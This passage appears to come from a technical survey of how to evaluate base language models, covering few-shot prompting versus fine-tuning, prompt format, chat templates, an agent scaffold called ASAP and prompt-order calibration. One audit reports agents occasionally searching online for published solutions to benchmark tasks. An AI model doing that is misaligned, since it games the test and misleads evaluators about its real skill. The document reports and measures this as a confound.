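Two later results also fit recognition. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt did as well as instruction tuning on 5,000. Three examples hold far less information than 5,000, so much of the benefit in both cases probably came from drawing on skill the model already had. Skianis and Likas had frontier AI models edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B directly so that it would do six simple word and number tasks without examples. The editors often measured how examples shifted the model's internal activity and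 wrote that shift into the weights. In the completed runs of one editor, Claude Fable 5.1, the edits typically changed 8,512 of 494 million weights and gave an average accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 89.3% for 16 examples in the prompt. For these tasks, the change needed to nearly match the examples was small enough to work by pointing to something the model already contained.

### Evidence for learning

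A model loses little by ignoring random labels because they follow no consistent pattern, but reversed labels do follow one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped "positive" and "negative" in its demonstrations, with 16 demonstrations per class, and did the same for other two-way tasks. The researchers graded the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the demonstrations would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed them perfectly would fall far below 50%.

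The accuracy of the GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Google's base PaLM models fell as low as 31%, and the post-trained text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The larger models in this experiment therefore used the pairing of inputs and labels. Even GPT-3 must have used it to some extent, or its accuracy would not have dropped to chance. Instruction tuning weakened the effect in PaLM, whose tuned versions never fell below chance.

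The same study replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" so that models could not rely on the labels' meaning. Accuracy fell a lot for small models but only a little for large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

Small models still struggle with reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), they gave the reversed answer on 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true and the reversed label, but this is always the case when there are only two labels.

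Even a model that successfully reverses labels learns only a little from the prompt. It already knows how to tell praise from complaint, and the demonstrations add only that the labels are swapped. *MatheMagic* (2025) set a harder test by changing the rules of arithmetic and asking models to infer the new ones from examples alone. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% and then dropped sharply after 128 examples, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed no clear improvement. GPT-5 is a post-trained model, so its result shows that models can learn new rules from a prompt, but not that base models can.

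### Hundreds of examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts than GPT-3 did, so testers can include hundreds or thousands of examples, which is called many-shot prompting. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models classify short questions and requests from five datasets, which had between 6 and 151 categories each. The main model was a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained further to handle up to 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised its accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by as much as 50.8. The program allowed only valid category names as output, so the gain did not come from learning to write them correctly.

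Min and colleagues had found almost no gain beyond eight examples. The number of categories probably explains much of the difference. Ten examples can cover at most ten of the 77 categories in a set of bank customers' queries, and a model can't learn from pretraining exactly where this bank draws the line between two similar complaints, so it has to learn that from the labelled data.

The model's use of the examples resembles looking up an answer more than working out a rule. Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model's attention so that it processed each example together with only a small group of others, while the test question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, which suggests that the model finds relevant examples and uses their labels. The shrinking benefit of searching for relevant examples in advance supports this. For the bank queries, choosing examples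 by their word overlap with the question beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500, because the longer prompt already contains most of the useful examples and the model can find them itself.

Some models don't benefit from longer prompts. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* found that performance fell sharply beyond about 900 examples. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples raised accuracy by about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini and 1.8% for o3-mini, both post-trained models. A model further pretrained to learn from many examples gained over 15%. A poor many-shot score can therefore mean that a model is bad at using long prompts, even if it could learn the task in another way.

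### A proof that prompting can imitate fine-tuning

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a proof that examples in a prompt can in principle replace supervised fine-tuning. The theorem concerns a base model and a version of it fine-tuned on a dataset of N examples. For any permitted error ε, there is a prompting method T and a dataset size N such that, for every input x and output y,

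TV( P_base(y | x, T), P_fine(y | x) ) ≤ ε

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any one set of outputs. For typical tasks, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The proof starts from the fact that fine-tuning is an ordinary algorithm run on finite data, so a computer can calculate the fine-tuned model's answers. It also uses an earlier result that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can carry out any computation if they have unlimited memory and time. Its final claim is that a base model with the whole fine-tuning dataset in its prompt will infer the fine-tuned model's mapping from inputs to answers.

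The theorem assumes that the model has unlimited context and computing power, can carry out any computation, and has access to the fine-tuning data. The assumption that it can carry out any computation is the most doubtful. The earlier work shows that a transformer with suitable weights can run any program, but nothing guarantees that a list of examples will make a pretrained model run the right one. The proof fills this gap by assuming that in-context learning is a form of statistical inference and that it succeeds. In the versions for limited data, Sharma adds a term, η, for errors in the model's in-context learning. The proof assumes that η is small, and more data may not reduce it.

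The amount of data is also impractical. To match the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities in m different contexts, with a vocabulary of V tokens and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples grows in proportion to

(mV / ε²) × log(m/δ)

With one context, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, the first factor alone is 5 million samples, more than a prompt of a million tokens can hold. The samples also have to come from the fine-tuned model, so the tester must already have it. A tester therefore can't use the theorem to work out how close a particular 20-example prompt comes to fine-tuning. The theorem also covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

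### Controlled comparisons with fine-tuning

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares putting new information in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on it. The information was invented, so it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For half of them, every training sentence put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. A model with the whole dataset in its prompt scored close to 100%. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

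In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms about invented creatures and, by a smaller margin, on reversed comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Its advantage nearly vanished when the test covered every consequence of a single fact about a category. Fine-tuning improved greatly, and sometimes overtook in-context learning, when the training set also included inferences that a model had drawn from the data. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an instruction-tuned model, so base models may behave differently.

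In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without instruction tuning, ranging from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They invented formal languages, in which a fixed grammar determines which strings of symbols are valid. They showed each model valid strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then measured how often it gave a new valid string a higher probability than an invalid one that differed by a single edit. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect discrimination scores 1.

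Fine-tuning generally beat in-context learning when the test used the same language as the training examples. With fine-tuning, every model family scored above 0.99 given enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. On altered versions of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the version closest to the original. In-context learning did worst when the same grammar used tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining.

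These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model given facts about a celebrity in its prompt can use its existing skills to read them and draw a conclusion. To learn a new grammar, it must absorb a statistical pattern from many strings, and changing the weights does this more reliably than prompting. Few-shot scores are therefore likely to fall furthest below what a model could do after fine-tuning when the task is to learn a new pattern. When the task is to reason from supplied facts, plain fine-tuning may score lower than few-shot prompting.

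### What a few-shot score measures

A few-shot score describes the base model alone if the examples only identify the task. If the examples also teach the model how to do it, the score is still a valid lower bound, but on the model's skill after seeing K examples, so the claim should include K.

The demonstrations in a prompt can supply very little data or quite a lot. With two possible labels, the labels of 16 demonstrations carry at most 16 bits of information. With 77 possible labels, those of 1,000 demonstrations carry up to about 6,270 bits (1,000 × log₂ 77), enough to define many of the category boundaries that the test covers. The example inputs also carry information, as does any development set that the tester used to choose K.

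On classification tasks, a tester can estimate how much the pairing of inputs and labels contributed to the score by rerunning the same prompts with random labels. In Min and colleagues' classification tests, scores with correct and random labels differed by 2.6 points on average, so most of the score did not depend on correct labels. Tasks such as unscrambling have no similarly simple check, because random answers also remove the pattern that identifies the task. GPT-3's 37.9% on cycled letters is evidence of what the model could do with 100 solved examples. Its 3.7% without examples is also a lower bound, because a clearer instruction might have raised it.

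## Making a test look like text the model would continue

Testers can also help a base model through format priming, which means wording and arranging a prompt so that the correct answer is the natural continuation of the text. A correct answer that fits the document badly can be less probable than a wrong answer or text that isn't an answer at all.

### The last word of a passage

In the LAMBADA test, a model reads a short passage and has to supply its last word. Base models are trained to predict the next word, but nothing in the passage shows that the next word is the last one. In an example from GPT-3's developers, someone buys a ball, a glove and a ____. The expected word is "bat", but "new" is also a sensible prediction, because the sentence could end with "new cap". Earlier researchers had dealt with this by banning words that tend to continue a sentence.

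The GPT-3 team instead turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. A line replaced the missing word, a full stop closed the sentence, and an arrow pointed to the answer. After several such examples, a model can infer that exactly one word follows the arrow. The results, in per cent, depended on the size of the model:

| GPT-3 model | Plain passage, no examples | One fill-in-the-blank example | 15 examples |
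|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 61.1 | 78.1 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Models of every size scored lower with one example than with none. The developers suggested that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. Adding an example also changed the layout, since the test without examples used the plain passage. With one example, the model therefore no longer had a familiar kind of sentence to continue, and it had too little evidence to learn the new rule. If the only answer it has seen after the arrow is "Bob", the rule might be to give a name, a character from the story or a single word. The smallest model didn't pick up the pattern even from 15 examples, and scored about half of what it reached on plain passages.

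The best lower bound therefore comes from the plain passage for the smallest model and from the exercise for the largest. The developers also found a significant minority of LAMBADA in GPT-3's training data, though their analysis suggested this had a negligible effect on the score.

### Answer letters and answer texts

Layout matters even more in multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models on ten tests in both the multiple-choice form (letter scoring) and the cloze form (text scoring). One example asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Under text scoring, the model only has to assign "iron" a higher probability than the other options. Under letter scoring, it also has to match iron to option B and treat the letter after "Answer:" as a reference to the list.

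ARC is a collection of grade-school science questions, nearly all with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Its Challenge set contains questions that simple retrieval and word-statistics methods get wrong. Five of the 15 models scored as follows, in per cent:

| Base model | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, text | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
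| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

A tester who used only letter scoring would conclude that Falcon-7B knows no science. Layout can also reverse a ranking. On ARC-Easy, the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B beats Falcon-7B by 44 points under letter scoring but trails it by 5 under text scoring, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use the letter format.

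Models learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter during pretraining. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its score based on answer letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then overtook its score based on answer text. Text scoring had already given a useful signal by then, so the sudden rise in the letter score mostly reflects learning the format.

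Text scoring understates the skill of strong models. Llama3-70B gets 31% of ARC-Challenge wrong under text scoring and 6.3% under letter scoring. Text scoring never shows the model the competing options, and it can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, however, where the options continue a running text, text scoring gave higher scores even for the strongest models. Llama3-8B scored 81.8% on HellaSwag by text and 63.8% by letter, though the two scores were nearly equal for Llama3-70B.

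Gu and colleagues recommend testing the model in both formats and keeping the better score. This is consistent with treating skill as a maximum, and choosing between just two formats inflates the score only slightly. With 1,000 questions and a true score of 80% in both formats, the better of two independent results would be about 0.7 points too high on average. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows this rule for most of its multiple-choice tests. It uses only the letter format for MMLU and some held-out tests, on which all the relevant models did much better in that format.

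Prompts that help post-trained models can hurt base models. In a small experiment on MMLU, Gu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but slightly lowered those of base models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Chess in game notation

Chess games have a standard written format, PGN, that suits a base model. A PGN record opens with lines giving the event, the players, the result and often the players' ratings, followed by numbered moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5". If the prompt is an unfinished record, nearly every plausible continuation is a move, and a program can read the move and check that it is legal. A model given a prose description of the position and asked for a good move might instead continue with a discussion of the position.

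A model that predicts game records well should predict blunders in a game between beginners, so high ratings in the header make strong moves more likely if the model has learned how ratings relate to play. Including the ratings is legitimate because they give no information about the position on the board. The result could still understate the model's skill, since the most likely move for a strong human player isn't always the best one. It could also overstate skill if the test consists of well-known openings, which the model may have memorised. Later moves in unfamiliar positions are better evidence.

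### Chat-style answers without fine-tuning

A base model can also imitate an assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of one answering questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested a prompt of this kind, called URIAL. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three fixed questions with example answers. The answers copy the style of a commercial chatbot by restating the question in a friendly way, giving a numbered list and finishing with a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

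The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models grade the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 3.18 with plainly written examples. It averaged 3.72 when a search program picked similar examples from a collection of 800,000, and 4.33 with URIAL. Its post-trained chat version averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their post-trained versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 against 4.44, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 against 4.67.

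Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. As further evidence, they fed a post-trained Llama-2 model's answers to its base version one token at a time. The post-trained model's token was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among its three most likely at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words such as "However" and "Thank", and became smaller later in the answer.

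This analysis makes the base model look more capable than it would be alone, because at each position the base model builds on the post-trained model's answer so far. The analysis measures how well the base model can follow a good answer, which is easier than producing one. The remaining 7.8% of positions also matter, because a 200-token answer would contain about 15 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose, and even one of them can change the direction of the answer.

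Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The post-trained version had the higher average in all nine pairs they compared. Four of the pairs show where the gap arose:

| Model family | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, post-trained | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, post-trained |
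|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL was ahead on the first turn only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Its main weakness was the second turn, partly because each example in its prompt contains only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The low second-turn scores in the table are therefore poor evidence of what the base models lack.

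The sampling settings also explain much of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Base models were much more sensitive to temperature than post-trained ones. A tester who samples both kinds of model at temperature 1 may partly be measuring this difference in sensitivity.

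Zhao and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples mattered. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with the full set and 6.94 with only the answers, so the questions contributed almost nothing. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04. Wrong labels had done little harm in Min and colleagues' classification tests, but a mismatched answer gives the model a bad pattern to copy. Adding three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the 8.27 of its post-trained version. Zhao and colleagues had searched for those examples using MT-Bench scores, so some of the gain may be luck.

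Results with URIAL show that a base model can write answers that a grader likes, at least on the first turn. They don't establish that fine-tuning adds only style, because style is a large part of what such graders reward. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, remained well behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics, and wrote that fine-tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding.

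### Chat templates

A chat template wraps a conversation in fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers train post-trained models on such templates, so testers normally use them. For a base model, the markers may be an unusual start to a document. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no template, with Qwen's own template, and with the one associated with DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The scores are in per cent:

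| Mathematics test | No template | Qwen template | R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 32.5 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 61.8 | 33.0 | 21.2 |
| Minerva Math | 15.1 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | 33.1 | 24.2 | 7.9 |

The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% with the R1 template and 26.5% with Qwen's template. The researchers hypothesize that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions and answers joined as plain text. If so, a bare question would be the most familiar prompt, the answer would be its natural continuation, and these base models would already have had something close to supervised fine-tuning.

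Memorisation may explain part of the result. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite problems from MATH-500, the test that accounts for almost two thirds of the average gain from dropping Qwen's template. A bare question looks more like the memorised document than a question surrounded by chat markers does. The gains on AMC and OlympiadBench were smaller, at 10.9 and 5.6 points, and on the AIME the model solved one more problem with the template than without it.

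Other studies have also found that templates affect scores. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the choice of template significantly changed the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Base, and it reports that model's main results without a template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with one solved example in the prompt, and applying the chat template lowered accuracy for all six. A tester who compares a base model with its post-trained version under one shared template may therefore underestimate the base model's skill and overestimate what the later training added.

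### Base models as software agents

An agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The software that runs this loop, called a scaffold, usually relies on system instructions, chat templates and a strict format for commands. Base models often produce malformed output under these conditions. Qin and colleagues adapted existing scaffolds into a method called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation) to test base models on whole tasks without fine-tuning them first.

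ASAP presents the task as an unfinished work log. In each entry, the model writes its reasoning under a Markdown heading, then a command between XML tags. The model stops at the closing tag. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the log between another pair of tags and starts the next entry. A run ends when the model submits its work, gets stuck or reaches 30 steps.

The log already contains three entries when the base model takes over. Qin and colleagues copied them from the start of a post-trained model's run on the same task, chosen at random from runs by Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. The entries show the format and may also list the project's files or open ones that could be relevant. Every base model received the same three entries for a given task.

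The scaffold also gives a hint the first time the model fails in either of two ways. If the model submits before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and returns a hint that at least one file needs an edit. If the model keeps repeating a command, the hint is to try a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the run. The hints are the same for every task, so they reveal nothing about a particular bug.

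To choose a format, the team ran two base models three times each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single run (pass@1) and in at least one of three (pass@3):

| Log format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 30.0 |
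| Markdown | 21.7 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 47.0 |
| XML | 27.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Markdown with XML | 33.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |

JSON requires the whole log to follow strict rules for brackets, quotation marks and escaped characters, which is awkward for free reasoning and computer code. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 4.3% with JSON, which is a valid but very loose lower bound on its skill. The mixed format leads plain XML by 4 to 6 points on pass@1 and by 7 to 12 on pass@3. Because there were only 100 tasks, this lead is less certain than the failure of JSON.

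The main experiment used the mixed format and ran six base models eight times on every task. It covered all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. It also included Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research over a collection of documents. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in per cent:

| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
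|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |

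The models ranked in broadly the same order across settings, but the scaffold also affected scores. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands than with SWE-agent. Reliability differed even more between models. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 of the 500 tasks in all eight runs, while Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once but none in every run.

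Qin and colleagues then gave four of the models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and ran them three times each in SWE-agent:

| Base model | Prompted, pass@1 | Fine-tuned, pass@1 | Prompted, pass@8 | Fine-tuned, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 19.6 | 24.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 24.6 | 46.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 53.2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 31.6 |

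Fine-tuning did not change the models' ranking, though four models are too few to show that prompted scores predict fine-tuned ones in general. The two stronger models improved by about 3 points and the two weaker ones by about 12. For the weaker pair, three attempts after fine-tuning solved more tasks than eight prompted attempts, so their prompted scores were well below what they could reach with a little training.

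The developers' post-trained versions did much better. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 34.2% as a base model and 49.4% after post-training, and MiMo-V2.5 scored 37.7% and 74.0%. Qin and colleagues warn that the protocols differ. The base models used ASAP, with its borrowed opening and hints, while the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent scaffold, so the differences of 15 and 36 points don't measure the effect of post-training alone.

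In the logs, the base models already did parts of the workflow but completed it less reliably than the post-trained versions. Qwen's base model, for example, used tests in 85.9% of its runs. After a failed test, though, the two base models made a valid new edit about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions. MiMo-V2.5's base version ended 34.7% of its runs without any edit to submit, compared with 1.6% for the post-trained version.

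### Whether a borrowed opening leaves a lower bound

The opening entries in ASAP come from a stronger, post-trained model working on the same bug, so they may already include part of the repair. Finding the right file in a large project can be a substantial share of it. Qin and colleagues checked that the three entries did not contain the solution. When they tried longer openings, some revealed parts of the correct edit, so they stopped at three.

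They also varied the length of the opening on the same 100 tasks, with these results in per cent:

| Borrowed entries | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, pass@1 | pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5-Base, pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |

In the first row, no other model helped with the task, so it supports the cleaner claim. Allowing for sampling error and cautiously counting each task as a single trial gives 95% lower bounds of about 17% for Qwen and 21% for MiMo. The scores with three entries are lower bounds on a different skill, completing a repair that another model has begun. The base model still had to write the edit that passed the tests, but a claim based on these scores should mention the other model's help.

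The extra 9 and 14 points could come from learning the format or from information about the bug, and the experiment can't separate the two. Qin and colleagues generated a second set of openings with GLM-5.3-Flash and found that no score changed by more than 3 points, so the results don't depend much on which model wrote the opening. Both sets could still contain useful information, because they explored the same projects in search of the same bugs. A better control would be an opening from an unrelated task, which, like an ordinary few-shot example, would demonstrate the format without revealing anything about the bug.

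The team did rule out internet searches as a significant source of outside help. Across 24,000 runs, the models tried to use the internet in 0.6% and seemed to be looking for a published solution in 0.07%. Even if all of those searches for a solution had succeeded, they would have added at most 0.23 points to any model's score. This audit can't detect fixes that a model memorised in pretraining.

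### The debate over evaluating base models

METR, which evaluates AI models, had earlier reported that GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training, did poorly in its agent scaffold. In an online discussion about whether to run more evaluations on base models, one participant thought METR's prompt had included perhaps ten solved examples, so it was a reasonable attempt. The participant expected a more specialised method to do better, but predicted that base models would consistently trail post-trained ones on software engineering, agency and mathematics.

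The ASAP results support both predictions. Both post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, and switching from JSON to a more natural log raised one base model's score more than sevenfold. A poor result in a single scaffold is therefore weak evidence about a base model's skill. The results don't show that METR underestimated GPT-4-base, because the models and tasks were different.

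A work log may also be natural text for newer base models, partly because their developers may have included many agent logs in pretraining. Qin and colleagues tested successive versions of a model they were pretraining. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the stage that first included such logs. That stage also trained the model on longer documents, so the logs may not explain the whole increase. Before the stage began, 97% of the model's commands were already valid, so the gain came mostly from getting better at fixing the bugs.

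Agent tests of this kind can help developers detect progress that other benchmarks miss. In the last third of the first pretraining stage, the average score on conventional tests rose by 0.25 points and the ASAP score by 2.23. In the second stage, which used more question-and-answer data, the conventional average rose by 2.31 points and the ASAP score by 0.73. Agent tests therefore complement conventional ones, but they take more compute because each attempt can run a model for up to 30 steps.

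On some tasks, base models do better than their post-trained versions. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three pairs of base and post-trained models imitate people answering 59 survey questions about the economy. The base models continued an interview transcript, and the post-trained models followed an instruction to play a participant. They measured the total variation distance between the simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The base models averaged 0.25 to 0.27 and the post-trained models 0.37 to 0.46.

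An even spread over the options would have scored 0.271, so the base models were hardly better than guessing on this measure. They did clearly better on a second measure, which treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error. When the researchers asked for the percentages directly, the post-trained model did better in two of the three pairs. An evaluator would miss the base models' advantage at imitation by testing only post-trained models or by asking base models only direct questions.

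## How much scores change with the prompt

In the ASAP tests, changing only the layout of the log raised one base model's score from 4.3% to 33.0%. The tester also chooses which solved examples to include in a few-shot prompt, what order to put them in and how to punctuate them. The prompt spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores on one task across equivalent prompts. Some studies instead report the standard deviation across prompts, which is smaller because it describes a typical distance from the mean.

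### Reordering four examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 orders. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

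The team traced these swings to three biases. The model was more likely to predict labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. A label's position could outweigh how often it appeared. When three of four examples were positive but the last was negative, the model classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative. The model was also more likely to predict words that are common in ordinary text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

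Such biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards one label, and the model can still tell the reviews apart. Under one prompt, it gave too many negative reviews a more than 50% probability of being positive. If the cutoff for labelling a review positive had been 68% instead of 50%, its accuracy would have been 94%. So a score near 50% under one order is weak evidence that a model can't recognise praise.

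### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data. The tester keeps the solved examples in the prompt but replaces the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels 50%. In their example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". For each real question, the tester then divides by these figures and picks the label with the highest result:

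score(label) = P(label | examples, question) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a review a 58% probability of being positive and 42% of being negative. Dividing by the probabilities for an empty input gives corrected scores of 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. In practice, the team averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs. GPT-3's developers had used a similar division on some datasets, but they left the examples out of the prompt, so their version could not correct for biases the examples introduce.

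The table gives the mean accuracy with four examples, in per cent, and the standard deviation over five randomly chosen sets of examples:

| Test and GPT-3 model | Uncalibrated mean | Standard deviation | Calibrated mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2.7 billion | 59.1 | 10.2 | 79.9 | 7.8 |
| Film reviews, 175 billion | 93.6 | 3.3 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| News topics, 2.7 billion | 43.3 | 8.3 | 71.1 | 8.5 |
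| News topics, 175 billion | 61.0 | 10.9 | 85.9 | 1.3 |

Calibration doesn't change the model's weights, so a calibrated score is still a lower bound on skill, and usually a tighter one. The choice of prompt still matters after calibration. For the smaller model on news topics, the average score rose by 28 points, but the variation between prompts stayed the same.

### Finding a good order

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that testers can't rely on a good order from a small model to work on a large one. One order of four film reviews gave 88.7% accuracy on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 models had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.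 Patterns of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, didn't transfer either.

Lu and colleagues also looked for good orders without using extra labelled data. Under most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many inputs the same label. They therefore had the model write its own unlabelled test inputs, labelled these under each order and preferred the orders that used the labels most evenly. The measure of evenness is the entropy,

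−Σ p(v) log p(v)

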